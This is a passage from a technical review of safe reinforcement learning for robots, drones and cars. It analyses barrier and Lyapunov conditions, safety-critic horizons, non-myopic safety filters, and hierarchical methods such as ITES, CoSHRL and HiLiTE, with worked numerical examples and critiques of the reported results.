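Applying this condition $n$ times gives $h(s_{t+n}) \ge (1-\alpha)^n h(s_t)$, so $h$ stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. The system therefore stays safe as long as every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition.

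This requirement is easy to miss. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone that flies around two spherical obstacles. The barrier function is $h = d - 0.6v$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres and $v$ is the speed of approach in metres per second. If the drone is 1.98 metres away and flying directly toward the obstacle at 3.3 m/s, along an axis on which it can brake at 3.2 m/s², then $h$ is zero and the drone is still in the safe set. After one step of 0.15 seconds it will be 1.485 metres away, and it must slow to 2.475 m/s by then to satisfy the condition, but full braking and air resistance together slow it only to 2.62 m/s.

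The check rejects every command in this state, even though the drone could still stop in time. The safety theorem of Autenrieb and colleagues assumes that no such states exist. None of their 100 test flights ended in a violation, but the barrier function does not meet this assumption everywhere in the safe set.

A Lyapunov function $L(s)$ is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere. If every action satisfies $L(s_{t+1}) \le L(s_t)$, a system that starts in the region where $L \le c$ stays there. If $L$ also keeps falling toward zero, the system reaches the target, whereas a barrier function only keeps the system inside the safe set. The designer again has to find a suitable function and make sure that some action always meets these conditions.

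A Lyapunov function can keep a robot safe along a planned path, as in the two-level design HiSaRL. For example, a slow robot might be 0.4 metres from the next point on its path, with the nearest obstacle 0.5 metres from that point. If $L$, the robot's distance to the point, never increases, the robot stays within 0.4 metres of it and can't reach the obstacle. A faster robot would need a function that includes its speed.

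The argument has to be repeated each time the high-level policy chooses a new point. If that point is 1 metre away, the region with $L \le 1$ may contain an obstacle, and the robot could hit it while getting steadily closer to its target. The high-level policy therefore has to place each new point so that the robot starts within a safe region around it.

Barrier functions can also constrain several two-level agents at once. In a hierarchical multi-agent design, a high-level policy can select a skill for each agent, such as merging or giving way, while barrier conditions restrict the low-level policies that carry out the skills. Each agent's condition then depends on what the others do. Two cars that drive towards each other at 4 m/s each, and can brake at 2 m/s², need a gap of 8 metres if both brake. If one car has to allow for the other not braking, it needs 12 metres to stop before they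 meet. Coordination at the upper level can justify the smaller gap, but the barrier condition then relies on each car carrying out the skill the high-level policy selected for it.

### Why a longer horizon needs a better model

Extending the check makes the layer more dependent on its model. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$, and the dynamics can multiply an existing error by up to $K$ per step. After $H$ steps, the error can be as large as

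$$\varepsilon\, \frac{K^H - 1}{K - 1}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1.05$, this is 0.13 after 10 steps, 0.48 after 25 and 2.1 after 50. A simulated fallback manoeuvre that stops with half a metre to spare would be convincing evidence over 25 steps but not over 50.

A cost critic estimates future cost without predicting the states in between, but its errors accumulate through the Bellman equation. If the two sides of the equation differ by up to $\varepsilon$, the critic can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a discrepancy of 0.001 can become an error of 0.1, which is as large as USL's threshold. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same discrepancy can cause an error of at most 0.01, but the critic then gives little weight to costs more than a few dozen steps away.

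Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) measured the effect of the horizon in experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Their critic estimates the probability that the robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure such as a fall. It learns from recorded runs, with each state labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to whether a failure occurred in the following $H$ steps. Several networks each produce an estimate, and the safety layer uses the average of the lowest ones.

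The layer corrects actions with almost the same formula as Dalal and colleagues, but adds a term to the denominator that grows with the disagreement between the networks. This term limits the very large corrections made when the slope is close to zero. With the published penalty weight of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.3 between the networks, the term nearly halves the correction for a slope of 0.01 and has no noticeable effect for a slope of 0.4. But it also weakens the protection where the networks disagree.

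Ju and colleagues trained critics with horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps on flat ground and tested them on flat and uneven ground, with either random errors in the actions or pushes twice as strong as in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, was best or close to best under most conditions. The one-step critic became less robust when disturbances were frequent. The 50-step critic earned lower returns and, in some tests, succeeded less often. These results come from curves averaged over five seeds. The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, which conflicts with the text.

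Ju and colleagues explain that a longer horizon makes the critic harder to train, because the critic has to connect failures with more distant causes and learn from noisier labels. They say it also overfits to the training conditions and becomes overcautious when conditions change. The layer then intervenes more often and can disturb a robot that was walking normally.

Longer horizons make the labels noisier. Suppose a random push knocks the robot over with a probability of 1 percent per step, whatever the robot is doing. A perfectly steady robot then receives the label "unsafe" 10 percent of the time with a horizon of 10 steps, 22 percent with 25 and 39 percent with 50. At 50 steps, the label reflects a good deal of luck and less of the robot's balance. Ju and colleagues reduce the weight of an unsafe label by 5 percent for each step before the failure, so a fall 50 steps away counts for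 only 8 percent as much as an immediate one. This limits the noise, but the 50-step critic then learns little from the distant failures that a shorter horizon would miss.

The critic was also less accurate on uneven ground, where it classified 18 percent of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 8 percent on flat ground. Another version of the layer used the simulator's standard equations to predict the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, it sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety when the robot was fine, and made unnecessary corrections. The version that learned directly from states and actions coped better with pushes, but the version that used equations did better when action errors were very frequent.

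A half-second horizon probably suits a walking robot, but it would be far too short for a fast car that has to brake. In a two-level agent, the horizon may also extend past the next subgoal. If the high-level policy chooses a subgoal every 10 steps, a 25-step horizon spans at least two subgoal changes, which the critic has to predict or treat as noise.

### Small corrections that lead to larger ones

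A safety layer can predict danger correctly and still make short-sighted corrections, because the usual rule is to make the smallest change to the current action. A drone heading for an obstacle may continue unchanged until the barrier condition forces it to brake hard and swerve, even though a slight turn a few seconds earlier would have been enough.

Autenrieb and colleagues measure the correction at each step by $\ell(s,u) = \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2$, where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command that the drone's ordinary controller proposes. Because of the square, ten corrections of 0.1 add up to 0.1, while a single correction of 1 counts as 1. A neural network $W(s)$ estimates the smallest total correction that the drone will still need if it satisfies the barrier condition at every step. The filter then solves

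$$\min_{u,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\xi^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(s') - W(s) + \ell(s,u) \le \eta + \xi, \quad \xi \ge 0,$$

and the barrier condition, which stays strict. The left side of the inequality is the present correction plus the change in the estimated future corrections. With a perfect estimate, it is zero for the best command and positive for all others that satisfy the barrier condition. The tolerance $\eta$ and the slack $\xi$ let the filter depart from the estimate, so an inaccurate network can't leave it without a solution.

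In one test flight, the proposed command satisfied the barrier condition at the start, so an ordinary filter left it unchanged. The left side for that command was 2.04, a sign of large corrections later. The new filter made an immediate correction of 0.72, which lowered the estimate of future corrections by 0.70. The total correction over the flight was 93.6 with the new filter and 218.0 with the ordinary one. The next table gives averages over 100 starting positions for four filters that use the same barrier condition.

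| Filter | Average total correction | Average time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Filter with a task value learned without obstacles | 188.8 | 0.50 |
| Filter with learned future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 |
| Planner that looks 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 |

A learned value helped little when its training did not account for the obstacles. The planner needed the smallest corrections but took more than seven times as long as the filter with learned future corrections. No flight with any of the filters broke a safety limit, so the gain was in efficiency. In the flight described above, though, the new filter also kept a minimum distance of 22 centimetres from the obstacles instead of 6.

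This design handles errors in the long-term estimate better than a cost critic. The layer may accept a dangerous action if a critic underestimates future cost. If $W$ is wrong, the drone makes unnecessary or badly timed corrections, but the separate barrier condition still determines which commands are safe.

Autenrieb and colleagues also compare two ways to use the estimate. The simpler one chooses the command with the lowest sum of the present correction and $W(s')$. If $W$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, each choice can add up to $2\varepsilon$ to the total, so over $N$ steps the bound is

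$$J \le J^\star + 2N\varepsilon,$$

where $J^\star$ is the smallest possible total. Their own filter limits the change in $W$ at every step. When these limits are added up, each intermediate value of $W$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. Only the first and last values remain:

$$J \le J^\star + 2\varepsilon + N\eta + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \xi_k.$$

With an error of 2 and the 90 steps of their test, the error term is 360 in the first bound and 4 in the second. However, the second bound also includes the slack, which nobody can limit in advance and may be large if the estimate is poor. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore do not claim that their filter is always better. Both bounds assume that the drone needs no further corrections after the last step.

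Once a flight is over, the slack is known, and a related formula gives an upper limit on the total correction without requiring $\varepsilon$. For the flight described above, the limit was 100.7, well below the ordinary filter's 218.0. Across three separately trained networks, with 100 starting positions each, this calculation confirmed an improvement in 299 of 300 cases.

These results depend on a known model of the drone, a fixed controller and obstacles that stay in the same places during training and testing. In a two-level agent, the low-level policy changes as it learns, and the actions it proposes depend on the subgoal. The estimate would need to take the subgoal as an input and be updated as both policies change. Even then, an early turn around an obstacle would be wasted if the high-level policy chose a subgoal in another direction a moment later.

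## Moving long-horizon safety to the high-level policy

A high-level policy can waste an early correction by changing the subgoal, but it can also make the correction unnecessary by choosing a safer subgoal. Several methods therefore leave long-term safety to the high-level policy, which already makes decisions at long intervals. If a subgoal lasts 20 steps, a 500-step episode contains only 25 high-level decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a cost at the end of the episode has a weight of 78 percent at the start. A critic that applied the same factor at every step would give that cost a weight of less than 1 percent. Raising the per-step factor would increase the weight, but small errors in the critic would then add up over many more steps.

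The hierarchy can thus make it possible to plan far ahead with little computation. However, the high-level policy does not choose the steps within an interval, so it has to learn how dangerous they are.

### How ITES chooses subgoals

ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety), the method of Gorbov and colleagues, puts safety into the training of both levels. It extends HRAC, a two-level algorithm that penalises subgoals more than about $k$ steps away. HRAC estimates this distance with a network that learns which pairs of states are within $k$ steps of each other. ITES adds two safety terms, so the high-level policy minimises

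$$L^{h} = -Q^h(s,s_g,g) + \beta_{\text{adj}} L_{\text{adj}}(s,s_g) - \beta_{\text{safe}}\, C_M(s_g,s) + \lambda\, Q_c^h(s,s_g,g).$$

Here $s_g$ is the subgoal, $g$ the final goal, $Q^h$ the expected task reward and $L_{\text{adj}}$ HRAC's distance penalty.

Unlike the cost model in a safety layer, $C_M$ takes no action as input. It estimates the probability that the subgoal itself is safe. It learns from a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states, since a model trained mostly on safe ones could score well by labeling every state safe. The policy receives more reward when the estimated probability is higher, so it tends to place subgoals well away from the edge of a danger zone.

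A subgoal can score well on both distance and safety and still be a bad choice. Suppose a robot stands half a metre from a circular danger zone that is 2 metres wide, and the subgoal is half a metre beyond the opposite edge. At 15 centimetres per step, the robot can get there in 20 steps, but it spends about 13 of them in the danger zone. This is why using the cost model alone led to the subgoals behind obstacles described earlier.

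The high-level cost critic $Q_c^h$ accounts for the journey. Its training records contain the total cost of each $k$-step interval, and it estimates the discounted cost from the choice of a subgoal to the end of the episode. In the example, it would learn a cost of at least 13 for the subgoal across the danger zone and a much lower one for a subgoal off to the side. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts itself during training:

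$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + Q_c^h(s,s_g,g) - d\,\big]^+.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the predicted cost exceeds the limit $d$ and shrinks otherwise. But the critic predicts only the remaining cost, so its prediction covers the whole episode only at the start. If the update uses states from all stages of an episode and cost builds up evenly, the average remaining cost is half the total. With a limit of 25, $\lambda$ could then stop growing when the total cost is about 50. Gorbov and colleagues measured average costs below their limits, so this caused no visible problem in their tasks.

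### Imagined steps for the low-level policy

The low-level policy can still cause a violation on its way to a good subgoal, for instance by accelerating too hard. ITES therefore trains it with a world model, an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state. Starting from a real state, the policy and the world model generate an imagined sequence of $n$ steps, where $n$ is a random number between 1 and $k-1$. The cost model scores the last state of the sequence, and the policy minimises

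$$L^{l} = -Q^l(s,a,s_g) - \beta^l_{\text{safe}}\, C_M(\phi(s_n),s),$$

where $Q^l$ is the expected intrinsic reward and $\phi$ extracts the part of the state that subgoals refer to, such as the position.

Since every length is equally likely, this score equals the average safety of the imagined steps over many samples. Gorbov and colleagues also tried summing the scores of all imagined steps, but training became less stable and the agent less safe. However, averaging can give a high score to a path that is briefly dangerous. With $k = 20$, a path with one certainly unsafe step and 18 safe ones still gets 95 percent of the highest possible score.

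Gorbov and colleagues write that the world model verifies actions before the agent executes them. In their algorithm, however, the model appears only in the training loss, and the agent executes whatever action the low-level policy chooses. ITES therefore has no safety layer at run time. The designer still has to choose the safety weights, which differ widely between tasks. The high-level and low-level weights are 800 and 6 in the maze and robot-arm tasks below, and 10 and 0.001 in Safety Gym.

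### Mazes and a robot arm

Gorbov and colleagues built two benchmarks for long tasks. In SafeAntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk around walls to reach a goal, and each step too close to a wall has a cost of 1. Episodes last up to 500 steps, with a cost limit of 25 in a C-shaped maze and 200 in a W-shaped one. In SafePusher, a seven-joint arm pushes an object to a target within 100 steps. Each step the object spends in a danger zone has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 25.

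The table compares ITES with flat agents, with results averaged over five seeds. CUP and FOCOPS approximate the cost constraint when they update the policy. PPO and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, used here with a Lagrangian penalty. One version of TD3 also trains on intermediate targets after a failure.

| Method | C maze: success | C maze: cost | W maze: success | W maze: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
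|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88% | 15.2 | 35% | 183 | 42% | 12.8 |
| TD3 with penalty and intermediate targets | 38% | 83.6 | 5% | 154 | – | – |
| PPO with penalty | 20% | 41.2 | 0% | 105 | 0% | 51.3 |
| TD3 with penalty | 13% | 133.5 | 0% | 128.7 | 5% | 54.7 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13 | 0% | 216.3 | 0% | 6.7 |
| FOCOPS | 0% | 19.4 | 0% | 141 | 0% | 55.8 |
| CUP | 0% | 6.8 | 0% | 103.5 | 1% | 46.1 |

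Three flat agents stayed within the limit in the C-shaped maze, mostly by standing still. The reward depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, so going around a wall lowers it at first. Gorbov and colleagues also blame excessive caution, which restricts exploration and keeps agents from distant goals. The flat agents did much better on shorter tasks. In Safety Gym's PointGoal1, an arena with round danger zones, they earned rewards between 12 and 15.8, compared with 19.6 for ITES.

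ITES's high success rate in the C-shaped maze comes mainly from the hierarchy. Plain HRAC, which ignores safety, and a version with a Lagrangian penalty on the high-level policy succeeded about as often. The safety terms lowered the cost, by 42 percent according to Gorbov and colleagues. The near-zero success of the flat agents therefore fits the finding by Nachum and colleagues that hierarchies mainly improve exploration. The flat agents' failure is weak evidence that a high-level policy can replace a safety layer, because none of them had a safety layer.

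Gorbov and colleagues also state that ITES met the budget consistently across seeds, but they report its cost in the C-shaped maze as 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, at least one of the underlying results exceeded 25, because costs between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 cannot vary that much.

They then removed parts of ITES. Without the low-level safety term, the cost in the C-shaped maze varied more, because the robot sometimes broke the constraint while travelling to a safe subgoal. In PointGoal1, an agent without the high-level policy could reduce danger only over ten imagined steps and was much less safe. Imagining more steps would have made the world model's predictions diverge.

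One small test compares ITES with Safe HIRO, the two-level agent with a safety layer by Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues. A car drives along a straight track between two boundaries. ITES earned a reward of 750, against 216 for Safe HIRO, but Safe HIRO did better on the benchmark's safety score (−480 against −229, where lower is safer). ITES needed only a yes-or-no cost, whereas Safe HIRO needs a differentiable one, so it was given a cost that included the distance to the boundaries. The track requires no detours, so the test provides little evidence about long-term planning.

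### A search that limits the worst outcomes

In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) doubt that two learning policies can share a cost budget. The high-level policy would have to set a new cost limit with every subgoal, and the low-level policy would have to perform well under any limit. Their method, CoSHRL, replaces the high-level policy with a search. The low-level policy first learns to move between nearby states without regard to cost. It also learns the probability distribution of each trip's cost.

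The search then grows a tree of waypoints from the start toward the goal. It picks a random new point and connects it to the tree by the shortest route whose total cost stays within the limit. If going through the new point shortens the route to any of its neighbours, the search reroutes them through it, provided the total cost still stays within the limit.

The limit applies to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose a route has two segments, and each independently costs 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The total cost is 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.01. The average is 2, but the worst tenth of outcomes averages 11, so a CVaR limit of 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$ rules out the route.

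Combining the distributions this way assumes the segments are independent. If a wet floor makes both segments' costs high at the same time, the total is 20 in a tenth of cases, so the worst tenth averages 20, nearly twice the estimate.

Lu and colleagues prove that the search approaches the best permitted route as it samples more points, and that any route it returns stays within the cost limit. The proof takes the learned distances and costs as given, so it covers the plan but not how the robot carries it out. They also assume that the low-level policy reliably reaches each waypoint. The search lets the designer change the cost limit without retraining.

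In a maze with two danger zones, CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly all runs, while two flat methods with cost constraints almost never did. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, CoSHRL exceeded the limit in 4, 6 and 6 percent of runs. Lu and colleagues then made the cost of each step in a danger zone random (0, 1 or 2) and set the limit to 10. The next table includes SORB, an earlier planner that ignores cost.

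| Planner | Average cost | Average over the worst share | Runs above 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, worst 90% limited | 7.90 | 8.47 | 16% | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, worst 50% limited | 6.68 | 9.20 | 11% | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, worst 10% limited | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.6 |
| SORB | 8.06 | – | 30.5% | 53.0 |

A stricter setting made high costs rarer and barely lengthened the path. But under the strictest setting, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 12.11, above the target maximum of 10. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the learned distribution, which divides costs into coarse steps and cuts off the rare high values. The model was therefore least accurate for the high costs that the constraint was meant to limit.

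### Counting past costs with HiLiTE

The cost critic in ITES looks only forward. HiLiTE, which Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, introduced, adds a backward cost value, the expected cost of having reached the present state. At the upper level, it requires on average over states that

$$\overleftarrow{V}(s) + V(s) - V_l(s) \le C,$$

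where $\overleftarrow{V}$ is the expected cost so far, $V$ the expected cost from now on and $V_l$ the expected cost of the current interval, which the first two terms both include.

The lower level has no cost limit. It earns a reward only for reaching the subgoal, minus a weighted estimate of the cost. Pankayaraj and Varakantham avoid the usual distance-based reward because a low-level policy with a cost limit might then stop short of the subgoal to reduce cost. They also see no good way to split one cost budget among many subgoals without being too strict or too lax.

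The proof shows that the agent can learn the backward value from ordinary records even in a two-level hierarchy. It assumes, among other things, that every attempt at a subgoal ends after a finite number of steps.

The backward value is an average over episodes, so it can be wrong about the current one. Suppose a robot reaches a doorway at a cost of 0 in half of episodes and 20 in the rest, and the remaining route costs 20. The expected total is 30, which meets a limit of 30, but half of the episodes end with a cost of 40. SOOPER's rule would detect the episodes that exceed the limit, because it tracks the actual accumulated cost.

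Pankayaraj and Varakantham tested HiLiTE in small worlds where each visit to a pit costs 10. In a four-room world with a cost limit of 30, HiLiTE met the limit and earned as much reward as a two-level agent without constraints, while two flat constrained methods exceeded the limit. In a grid with limits of 60 and 90, the flat methods met the limits but earned far less than HiLiTE. Reaching the goal there earned 5,000 points if the agent had first fetched a key and 1,000 if it had not, and HiLiTE came close to 5,000. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without exact totals.

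HiLiTE's high-level policy chose from a short list of fixed subgoals, three or seven in the grid. The designer had therefore already done much of the work of finding safe and reachable subgoals, which ITES has to learn to do.

### What can go wrong between two subgoals

All three methods address danger between subgoals by estimating the safety cost of the paths the low-level policy takes. Each estimate is valid only for a particular low-level policy. CoSHRL fixes that policy before it searches. In ITES, both levels keep learning, so old records may describe paths that the current policy would not take.

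The high-level policy also can't react in the middle of an interval. Suppose a subgoal lasts 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, and a cart enters the corridor after the third step. The next decision comes 1.7 seconds later, and a cart moving at 3 m/s travels about 5 metres in that time. The low-level policy can respond only if it can observe the cart and has learned what to do. The robot in SafeAntMaze observes its own position and movements but not obstacles. ITES can therefore learn where the walls are in one maze, but it would not detect a change in their position.

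In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation with Congestion Estimation* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2025), the robot gets a new subgoal once it is within 0.5 to 2 metres of the current one, and this distance grows as the area becomes more crowded. If the robot has not come close enough after 30 seconds, it gets a new subgoal anyway. But neither rule triggers a new subgoal in response to a pedestrian stepping in front of the robot while the current subgoal is still far away.

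In a simulated restaurant with 23 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in every run when people moved at 0.5 m/s, in 90 percent of runs at 0.8 m/s, and in 78 percent at 1.2 m/s. Although the low-level policy was trained with constrained policy optimization to avoid collisions, it still had trouble in dense crowds. For use on a physical robot, Gao and colleagues therefore reintroduce a simple safety layer to block speed commands that would lead to a collision with a pedestrian.

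The limits are also weaker than a state-wise constraint. In the W-shaped maze, ITES counts as safe with an average cost of 183, which means an average of 183 steps too close to a wall. A CVaR limit is stricter about bad episodes but still allows some unsafe steps. Only a limit of zero forbids them all. Lu and colleagues set this limit in a maze where the agent sees only camera images, and CoSHRL still entered the danger zone in 2 percent of runs.

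### With and without a safety layer

Without a safety layer, nothing stops a dangerous action once the low-level policy has chosen it. This matters most early in training. After 30,000 random steps in the C-shaped maze, ITES's cost model detected only 20 to 30 percent of the dangerous states. It needed about 500,000 training steps, or 1,000 full episodes, to become reasonably accurate. A safety layer using the same model would have missed the same dangers, but it could have blocked those the model detected.

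Leaving out the safety layer also has benefits. The agent executes the actions its policy proposes, so its training records contain no mismatch between proposed and executed actions. It needs no formula for correcting actions and can learn from costs that have no useful gradient. There is also no overcautious layer to block the route to a good subgoal.

*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps safety checks at both levels of the policy that drives a simulated car. Once a second, the high-level policy chooses a lane and a target point, which define a path. A formula scores the risk of this path from the positions of nearby vehicles. If the risk is too high, the agent switches to the most valuable option with an acceptable risk, or to the least risky option if none is acceptable.

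The low-level policy steers and accelerates ten times a second. When the risk is too high, the agent considers all actions between the proposed one and that of a conservative driving controller, and executes the one with the highest estimated value. If a path looked safe at first but becomes risky within the second, the agent also drops it, and the high-level policy chooses a new one before the interval ends, whereas it would have to wait when the cart enters the corridor.

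In simulated traffic, the checks lowered the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.03 percent and the average speed only from 12.68 to 12.61 m/s. With traffic from recorded highway data, the collision rate fell from 0.05 to 0.02 percent. These rates can't be shares of the 100 test episodes, so they are presumably shares of time steps. A flat agent had the lowest collision rate in the simulated traffic, 0.01 percent, but it drove at only 8.87 m/s.

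Jin and colleagues switched all the checks on or off together, so the improvement can't be traced to one level. They added the lower check because a path that was safe when the high-level policy chose it can become dangerous through the low-level policy's actions or a sudden change in traffic. But the lower check is not a strict safety layer, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may be the risky one the policy proposed.
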